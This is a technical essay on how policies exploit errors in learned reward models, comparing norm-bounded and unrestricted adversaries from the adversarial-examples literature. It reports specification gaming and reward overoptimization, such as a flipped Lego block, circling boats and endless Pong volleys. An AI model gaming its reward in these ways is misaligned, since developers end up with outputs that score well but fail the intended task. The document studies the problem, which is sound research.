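# Norm-bounded and unrestricted adversaries as models of optimization against a learned objective

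## Learned objectives, policies and adversarial examples

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system being trained, called the policy, assigns probabilities to possible outputs, such as written answers or robot movements, for each prompt or situation. Many tasks have no formula for the score, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on human or machine judgments and use its scores. Some of those scores are wrong, and training can push the policy toward bad outputs that score highly, a problem called reward exploitation.

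Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network err, grew largely out of worries about attackers. It has well-developed terms for how a network fails when something searches for its failures. But most of it assumes an opponent who is allowed to make only small changes to an existing input, and a policy in training may not resemble such an opponent.

### Why developers learn a reward

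The alternative to learning a reward is to write it by hand. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 examples of behaviour that satisfied an objective as written without achieving what the designer intended. In one, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a bonus for hitting green blocks along the track led the agent to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly, although the goal was to finish the race. A designer can fix the Lego reward by also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the two blocks line up, but someone has to think of each requirement in advance. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute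 the difficulty to users, who often understand the task only implicitly.

People can often recognize a good result that they could neither specify nor demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. A person could in principle score everything the robot does, but reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, which makes this far too time-consuming. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a network on a small number of human judgments and used it to score the rest. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 judgments, collected in under an hour.

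### From comparisons to a policy

The judgments are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent answers this way than when they assigned absolute scores. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labelers pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.

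Next comes the reward model. It is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, $\hat r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. To connect these numbers to the comparisons, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

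$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference in points giving the chance that one player beats the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Writing $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $D$ for the dataset, this amounts to minimizing the loss

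$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

A pair adds about 0.05 to the loss, before averaging, if the chosen answer scores 3 higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores 3 lower. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, because only the differences between scores enter it. The loss also contains no term for an answer that appears in no pair, so that answer's score depends entirely on how the network generalizes from the answers it was trained on.

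The last step is to raise the score. In reinforcement learning, the policy repeatedly generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually also subtract a penalty for drifting from the base policy (the policy before any optimization against the reward), measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Best-of-n is simpler and changes no parameters. It draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The whole pipeline is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert describes it as one part of current post-training, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

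### True reward, proxy reward and error

The true reward $r(x,y)$ is the quality that the developers want, and the proxy reward $\hat r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives. The proxy's error is the difference:

$$e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r(x,y).$$

Rearranged, the proxy reward is the true reward plus the error. Optimization raises the sum, and nothing in the procedure favours the first term over the second. (Because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, the error only has a definite size once both rewards are on a common scale.)

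In practice nobody observes the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and measured both rewards while optimizing against a proxy. The gold reward rose at first, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, a stage they call overoptimization. Because the gold model is itself a network, a smaller network trained on its labels may share its faults, so the measured gap between the two rewards need not match the gap between the proxy reward and human judgment.

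### Average error and selected error

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which are pairs from the same source as the training data that were kept back for testing. This accuracy is an average over all the pairs, but an optimizer selects the outputs that the reward model scores highest. The invented scores below show how much the model's average accuracy can differ from its accuracy on those outputs.

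| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| G | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| H | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| I | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| J | 0 | 10 | +10 |

The proxy gives the correct reward for nine of the ten answers. It also ranks 36 of the 45 pairs correctly, or 80%, since every mistake involves J. But picking the answer with the highest proxy reward selects J, the worst of the ten. Picking at random would give an average true reward of 4.5.

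Weaker selection can raise the true reward. Suppose the base policy produces each answer with equal probability and best-of-n picks the draw with the highest proxy reward. With a single draw, the expected true reward is 4.5. With three draws it rises to about 5.3, because the draws usually include only answers that the proxy scores correctly. With ten draws, J is probably among them, and the expected true reward drops to 3.0. With sixteen it is 1.6. The expected proxy reward climbs from 5.5 to 9.8 over the same range. A single bad score can therefore produce a rise and fall like the one that Gao and colleagues measured, and a developer who stopped at three draws would have had no reason to object to the proxy.

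Making J rarer improves the test result without removing the problem. If J has probability $p$, it adds only $10p$ to the average error, but the error is still 10 once a search finds J. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Best-of-n also samples randomly, so it would have the same trouble finding the failure. Reinforcement learning might not have this trouble if a path of gradually rising scores leads to the failure.

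Failures of this kind fall under Goodhart's law, an adage named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count adversarial robustness as another instance of the law.

Selection on a proxy reward can favor error even when no single error is huge. Gao and colleagues analyze the case in which the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, an answer whose proxy reward is 2 points above average has an expected true reward only 1 point above average, and the other point comes, on average, from error. The expected true reward still rises with the proxy reward in this case. For the true reward to fall, the error has to be more like J, large exactly where the proxy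 is highest.

Errors in real reward models are often systematic rather than random. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. Their model with 6.7 billion parameters did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people chose the edited version. When the edits made the summary shorter, though, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people chose it 76.4% of the time. The model was biased toward longer summaries, which is hard to see in the overall results, and a policy can raise its score by writing more.

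The same researchers also trained a series of policies to optimize a reward model increasingly strongly. Labelers liked the summaries better at first, but under stronger optimization their preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with its scores. This experiment used an earlier version of the reward model, so it does not show that the version with the near-human figures would have failed at the same point.

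As a policy learns, it also changes the behaviour that the reward model has to score. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless volleys. The reward model had captured part of the true reward from early play, and the agent then maximized that part. Collecting new comparisons throughout training reduced the problem, because people could judge new behaviour as it appeared. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an underlying mismatch between fitting a reward model to compare outputs and using it to train a policy.

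Later comparisons of many reward models gave similar results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, low scores gave a rough warning of poor results after PPO, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Exploitation does not explain all of the gap between accuracy and policy quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested a reward model built to rank every answer correctly but give them all nearly equal scores. It produced worse policies than less accurate models did, because its signal was too faint to learn from quickly. A disappointing policy is therefore not by itself evidence of reward exploitation.

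More data helps, but perhaps slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analyze a simplified model in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed. They prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows at most roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would then raise this limit by a factor of about 1.4. Their experiments with language reward models fit this form closely.

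### Adversarial examples and threat models

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". In its example, a small, carefully calculated change to a photograph of a panda causes a network to label it a gibbon with high confidence. Gilmer and colleagues adopt this definition because it does not mention small changes, and they stress that what matters is who supplied the input, regardless of its appearance. They also note that much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a slightly altered copy of an input that the network handles correctly.

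A threat model specifies which adversaries a network is claimed to withstand. According to Carlini and colleagues, it typically states the adversary's goals (causing any mistake, or one particular mistake), knowledge (for instance, whether it can see the network's parameters or only query it) and capabilities (what it may change). Without a threat model, nobody can test the claim properly, because either no experiment counts against it or an unrealistically powerful attacker refutes it at once.

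A reward model is also a network, and its inputs include the policy's outputs. Answer J fits the broad definition fairly well if one treats the training process as the attacker. The goal fits only loosely, because an attacker wants a mistake, whereas training raises the proxy reward, which both better answers and errors can do. As for the attacker's knowledge, PPO needs only the scores of the answers it samples, though it gets a great many of them.

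The usual threat model looks least suitable in what it assumes about the adversary's capabilities. Most defences that Carlini and colleagues survey assume an adversary who starts from a natural input and may move it only a small distance, commonly measured by an Lp norm. A policy writing an answer has no such starting input. It can produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and Lambert lists repeated text, sudden language switches and strings of special characters among the results of too much optimization. But the policy is still constrained, because it starts from a base policy that makes most strings of text very improbable, and developers often penalize it for moving away from that base. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the danger as optimizing so hard that one leaves the range of typical outputs, which suggests that how far the policy has moved matters as much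 as what it could in principle write.

The opponent a reward model faces could be modelled in at least three ways: as an adversary confined to inputs near a known one, as an adversary that may submit any input, or as an optimizer limited by its divergence from the base policy. Experiments can partly settle which of these describes how trained policies exploit learned rewards. This matters for what a developer may conclude from a test, because a reward model whose scores hold steady under every small change to answers A to I could still give answer J a score of 10.

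## The norm-bounded adversary

A claim that a network withstands small changes needs a measure of size. A digital image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, so the difference between an image $x$ and an altered copy $x'$ is also a list of numbers, $\delta = x' - x$. Researchers usually measure it in one of four ways:

- The L0 norm counts the entries of $\delta$ that are not zero. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same.)
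- The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, $\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$.

For the change $(3, -4, 0)$ these come to 2, 7, 5 and 4. The ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ is the set of all inputs within that distance of it:

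$$B_p(x,\varepsilon) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

A norm-bounded adversary may submit any input in the ball and none outside it. The choice of norm determines what kind of change counts as small. An L0 adversary may change a few pixels completely, while an L-infinity adversary may change every pixel slightly. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that an L2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 levels of brightness, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the adversary may change every one by up to 8 levels.

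### From the smallest change to the worst change

The earliest version of the problem had no fixed radius. Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes their problem as minimizing $\|x - x'\|_2^2$ on the condition that the network assigns $x'$ the chosen label. Because nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty for any other label and used a standard optimization algorithm to minimize the sum of the distance and the penalty. On some datasets people could not tell the resulting images from the originals. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the errors were not specific to one training run.

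Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, instead fixed the radius and asked how much damage an adversary could do within it. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Each pixel may affect the output only slightly, but an adversary who changes thousands of pixels, each in the harmful direction, can add these effects into a large one. This suggested an attack that takes very little computation, the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the network's loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of test images at a radius of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Training on such images cut the error rate for that kind of network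 to 17.9%. Training with random changes of the same size left it at 86.2%, which makes sense if random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out.

A single step finds the worst change only if the loss is close to linear across the whole ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore treated the search for the worst change as an optimization problem in its own right. Write $t$ for an image's true label and $L(\theta, x, t)$ for the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$, which is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. Their training objective is

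$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, t)\Big].$$

The adversary tries to find the most damaging change to this image (the inner maximum), while the developer tries to choose parameters for which even the most damaging changes do little harm (the outer minimum). If the objective were close to zero, then for almost every image from the distribution, no attack within its ball would succeed, whatever method was used to find it.

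For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put any pixel that has left the ball back on its edge (the projection).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. In a thorough test, also repeat the whole procedure from new random points and keep the most damaging result.

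As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one step is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, t)\big)\Big).$$

For CIFAR-10 they trained with a radius of 8 levels and seven 2-level steps. A pixel with brightness 120 must then stay between 112 and 128. If the attack starts the pixel at 125 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, the first step moves it to 127. The next would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128. After the seventh step, the developer updates the network's parameters to give the altered image the original's label. This is standard adversarial training, and it takes a lot of compute because every update needs several extra passes through the network.

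PGD can in principle get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different places in the ball, but their final losses were all very similar, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients, though they conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

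Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, at a radius of 0.3. An ordinary network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the one-step attack. Results on CIFAR-10 were weaker, at 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. These numbers depend on how hard the tester searches. The MNIST network scored 93.2% when the attack took 40 steps from one starting point, but 89.3% when it took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Accuracy under a given attack is therefore an upper limit on the network's robustness, because a better attack could lower it.

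### What a certificate proves

A certificate gives a lower limit. It is a proof that a network's prediction stays the same throughout the ball around a particular input, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. For large networks such proofs are hard to get directly. Cohen and colleagues get around this by changing the classifier. Their method, randomized smoothing, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, asks an ordinary network to classify each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. If the most frequent class has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, then the smoothed prediction is constant within an L2 radius of

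$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 1.16.

Randomized smoothing works because a small shift of the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. For two classes, Cohen and colleagues show that, of all the networks that give the winning class probability $p_A$ on the old cloud, the one that gives it the least on the new cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even with that network, the winning class keeps more than half the votes as long as the shift is smaller than $R$. The proof assumes nothing about how the network works inside. But nobody can compute $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly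 for a neural network, so the tester has to estimate them from samples, and the certificate holds only with a high probability that the tester chooses in advance.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, the method gave predictions that were both correct and provably constant within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. This fell to 37% at a radius of 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67% for the network certified at 0.5 to 44% for the one certified at 3.0.

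A certificate covers only one input and the ball around it, so a new image needs a new certificate. It proves only that the output is constant within that ball, and a constant output can be correct throughout the ball only if the true label is constant there too. For a reward model, the equivalent would be a proof that the score of a given answer cannot change by more than some amount within a ball, which would not show that the score was accurate in the first place.

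### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

Many early defences looked strong only because the attacks on them were weak. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and ran it on 49 published defences. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, and by more than 30 percentage points in eight. AutoAttack has since become the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. An ordinary network listed there classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0% under attack at radius 8/255. The network by Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under the same attack, close to their own figure, so their evaluation has held up well.

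The top network on the leaderboard, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), classifies 93.68% of images correctly when they are unaltered and 73.71% under attack. For about one image in five, it is right at first but wrong after a change of at most 8 levels per number. The leaderboard has no entries newer than 2024, and stronger networks may exist elsewhere. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a different network as the most robust, at 75.28%, but RobustBench lists a stronger attack that reduces this to 73.10%. On ImageNet, at half the radius, the best of four networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reached 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images. On images built to make them disagree with another robust network, all four agreed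 with people only about as often as chance.

Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar design, and the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

More computing power has helped, but Bartoldson and colleagues doubt it will be enough. Their best network, trained on 300 million synthetic images, beat the previous record by about 3 points. Extrapolating from smaller runs, they predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% and that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ computing operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors then in use. The estimate assumes training methods like those of 2024, and better ones could change it a great deal. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models,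 calls even this simple problem largely unsolved.

### Whether the true label stays constant

Many researchers adopted this adversary partly because it is precisely defined. A radius of 8/255 means the same thing in every laboratory, and *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) credits such fixed limits with making attacks and defences easy to compare. However, few real attackers have to keep their changes small, as Gilmer and colleagues objected.

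Another attraction of the norm-bounded adversary is that nobody has to look at the altered images. Under the broad definition of an adversarial example, someone has to determine the correct label for every altered input. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain the narrower definition as a way to avoid this. If changes within the ball never alter the true label, the original image's label applies to every point in the ball, and a computer can check millions of attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues had a reason to believe that very small changes preserve the label, since a typical digital image does not record differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, but that reason does not extend to changes of 8/255.

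If the true label changes inside the ball, the network can make a different kind of error. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input $x^*$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ whose true label differs from that of $x$, although the network gives both the same label. Robustness tests count this error as a success because the prediction did not change.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple case in which a classifier must tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier measures the point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates. It gets nearly every test point right, because the ten missing coordinates usually contribute little to the distance. But an adversary can push a point on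 the inner sphere outward along those ten coordinates until it lies on the outer sphere, without changing the classifier's output. Because the output stays the same, no test for unstable predictions around the inner point would reveal the problem.

To test real networks, the same researchers used handwritten digits. Their program searched the training images of other digits for the closest match to a given image, allowing small shifts and rotations, then altered the image to resemble the match while staying within a set distance of the original. Forty people then labelled the results. In the fuller 2020 version of the study, by Tramèr and colleagues, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 images altered under an L0 measure (with about 25 changed pixels in a typical success). Under an L-infinity limit, the program changed the label of only 21% of images at radius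 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. One of the researchers, altering images by hand, changed the label of 88% at radius 0.4.

The robust networks did badly on these images. Among the images at radius 0.4 that people had relabelled, an ordinary network gave the new label 51% of the time, and one robust network did so only 8% of the time. Another network had a proven accuracy of at least 87% at that radius. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 images altered by the program, consistent with the proof, but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is valid, but it measures accuracy by agreement with the original label, which was no longer correct for many of these images.

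Adversarial training pushes networks toward this error because its objective assigns the label $t$ to the whole ball. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at several radii and found that the networks agreed with people less often on the altered digits as the radius grew.

A radius of 0.4 is very large, which limits how far the result carries over. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary with a radius above 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Tramèr and colleagues used digits because that was the only task on which networks had become robust at such radii. The problem seems to be smaller at the standard CIFAR-10 radius, but still present. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. Their human study was small, but it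 suggests that part of the remaining gap on the leaderboard comes from errors in the scoring, and that a network with perfect judgment would not reach 100%.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify any input, because the nearest example would always have the right label. Much the same seems to hold for rewards. Anyone with a distance measure under which nearby answers always had nearly equal true rewards would already know most of what a reward model is supposed to learn.

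### Small changes to text

A tiny change to a text can reverse its meaning. Suppose the answer "Mixing bleach with ammonia is dangerous" has a true reward and a proxy reward of 8 each. Inserting "not" before "dangerous" might lower the true reward to 0, while inserting "very" would barely change it. Both edits add one word, so a limit on the number of words changed cannot distinguish them. Training the reward model to keep its score steady under every one-word edit would therefore teach it to give the false answer an 8 as well, an error of +8. Tramèr and colleagues mention a study in which annotators, on request, changed the meaning of a document with as few alterations as they could.

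An error of this kind works differently from answer J in the earlier example, which the optimizer favors for its high score. Inserting "not" leaves the score at 8, so the policy neither gains nor loses by it. The false answer will therefore outscore the true one if it has any slight advantage elsewhere, such as a more reassuring tone that the reward model scores higher.

A limit on edits is nonetheless the most direct replacement for the norm ball. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It can be counted in characters, which suits an adversary who makes typing errors, or in words, which suits one who rephrases. Some researchers also restrict substitutions to synonyms to try to preserve the meaning.

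Text is discrete, so PGD cannot run on it directly, and the adversary has to search through candidates. For an answer of 50 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 2.5 million ways to replace one word, and a computer can score them all. There are about 3 trillion ways to replace two, so when the adversary is allowed more than an edit or so, a failed search is weak evidence that no harmful edit exists.

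The other replacement puts the ball inside the network. A language model first converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The adversary may move each embedding within an L2 or L-infinity ball, and PGD works as it does for images. But most points in such a ball are not the embedding of any token, so the adversary may find a damaging point that does not correspond to any text. A very small ball may not contain the embedding of any other token, in which case a model that is stable throughout the ball may still be unstable when a single word changes.

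The scale of the embeddings also matters. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed the inner layers of image networks during training, networks whose inner values had no upper limit learned to make those values very large, so a change of fixed size had little effect. The same might happen with a reward model trained on perturbed embeddings if training can rescale them.

### A linear error worked through

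How much false reward an adversary can collect depends heavily on the kind of ball. Suppose a reward model's error is a weighted sum of 1,000 numerical features of the answer, each with coefficient 0.01:

$$e(z) = 0.01\,(z_1 + z_2 + \cdots + z_{1000}).$$

Each feature can range from −10 to 10, and the starting answer has every feature at 0, so its error is 0. Under an L-infinity limit, the adversary does best by raising every feature by the full radius, as in the fast gradient sign method. The gain is the radius times the sum of the coefficients, $0.1 \times 10 = 1.0$. Under an L2 limit, the gain is the radius times the L2 norm of the coefficients, $0.1 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$.

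| Limit on the adversary | Best move | False reward |
|---|---|---|
| L1 radius 0.1 | One feature up by 0.1 | 0.001 |
| L2 radius 0.1 | Every feature up by about 0.003 | about 0.03 |
| L-infinity radius 0.1 | Every feature up by 0.1 | 1.0 |
| L0 limit of 10 features | Ten features up to 10 | 1.0 |
| Only the range −10 to 10 | Every feature up to 10 | 100 |

At the same radius, the L-infinity ball allows about 30 times as much false reward as the L2 ball. An L2 ball would need a radius of about 3.2 to contain the whole L-infinity ball, and it would then also allow a false reward of 1.0. A statement that a reward model is robust "at radius 0.1" therefore means very little without the norm. The number of features also matters, because with 2,000 of them the L-infinity figure would double even though no single feature would move any further.

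Free search yields 100 times as much error as the L-infinity ball, but that figure depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real reward model. The calculation treats the features as independent, but perhaps no text could have all 1,000 at their maximum, just as no answer is both very long and very short. The calculation also leaves out the true reward. If each step up in a feature lowered the true reward by 0.02 while adding 0.01 of error, the proxy reward would fall, and the policy would lower the feature instead.

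The most misleading assumption is the constant slope. If the error were linear, a test in a tiny ball would reveal the slope, and we could multiply it to get the result of free search. Real networks are close to linear only near the starting point, if at all, and Mądry and colleagues found that damaging changes lined up less and less with the initial gradient as they grew larger. The error might level off outside the ball, which would make 100 far too high, or it might only begin there. Suppose each feature adds no error until it has risen by more than 0.1, and adds 0.01 per unit after that. No attack within the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 would then find any false reward, but free search would still collect 99.

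## Unrestricted and semantic adversarial examples

To describe an adversary who may leave the norm ball, Gilmer and colleagues ask what the finished input has to achieve instead of how far it has moved. They distinguish five classes of attacker:

| Attacker | Starts from a given input? | Limit on the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Yes | People cannot tell it from the original | No convincing real case |
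| Content-preserving perturbation | Yes | It keeps the content of the original | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | No | It seems like a real input to people | Advertisement that secretly gives orders to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | No | It delivers a certain content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | No | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

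The pirate has to start from a recording of one particular match, but can crop the picture or film a television screen to evade software that looks for copies. Viewers notice the changes but do not mind, because they want the attack to succeed. Someone who hides a command in an advertisement can record almost anything that does not alarm the people in the room. If the room is empty, the attacker is unconstrained. A spammer writes a new message from scratch, and it can look suspicious as long as the advertisement gets through.

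Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would have to make undetectable changes, and found none. Researchers often motivated the problem with altered stop signs that fool self-driving cars, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead. The norm ball is also a poor model of what people can detect. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in every Lp norm.

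They also tried a content-preserving attack on the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity limit. They changed only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, and the network's accuracy fell to zero although the digits remained readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors. This attack took a median of six tries to find an error and needed no access to the network's parameters.

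An unconstrained attacker can submit any input that the other four can, so a network that withstands this attacker withstands them all, but the reverse does not follow. Gilmer and colleagues call it hardness inversion when a published defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. This probably means that the tester searched poorly for inputs the stronger attacker could use.

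### Knowledge and order of play

An attacker can be more dangerous if it can see inside the network (the white-box setting) than if it can only submit inputs and read the answers, perhaps a limited number of times (the black-box setting). A social media site might ban an account after its first prohibited upload, so a test that allows thousands of attempts could exaggerate the danger there.

The order of moves also matters. If the attacker must choose a method before the defender trains a network, the method produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the defender goes first, the attacker can fit the inputs to the trained network, and the defender has no fixed distribution to learn. Most research on norm-bounded attacks assumes this second order, which is harder for the defender. Spam filtering is a repeated game in which spammers and filter developers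 keep responding to each other.

A developer who trains a reward model once and then optimizes a policy against it makes the reward model the defender that moves first. Christiano and colleagues made the game a repeated one by continuing to collect comparisons during training.

### Two meanings of "unrestricted"

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) uses "unrestricted" broadly, for an adversary that may submit any input. Most papers on images use the word more narrowly, for an attack that has no limit on the norm of the change but must leave the picture looking natural and showing the same thing. "Semantic adversarial examples" is a less confusing name for the inputs this narrower kind of attack produces, since the attacker changes something meaningful, such as colour, pose or (in text) wording.

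Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give the narrow sense a formal definition. The attacker transforms an image $x$, which the network labels correctly, into $x'$ by a method that no Lp limit on the pixels defines. The result counts if it meets three conditions:

1. People give $x'$ the same label as $x$.
2. The network gives $x'$ a different label.
3. People rate altered images as nearly as authentic as real ones, so that $|\mathbb{E}[R(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)]| \le \Delta$, where $R$ is a person's rating and $\Delta$ is a tolerance chosen in advance.

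A definition of adversarial examples that compares each image with an original excludes images made from scratch. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) counts any image as adversarial if it looks realistic to people and the network mislabels it, whether or not it has an original.

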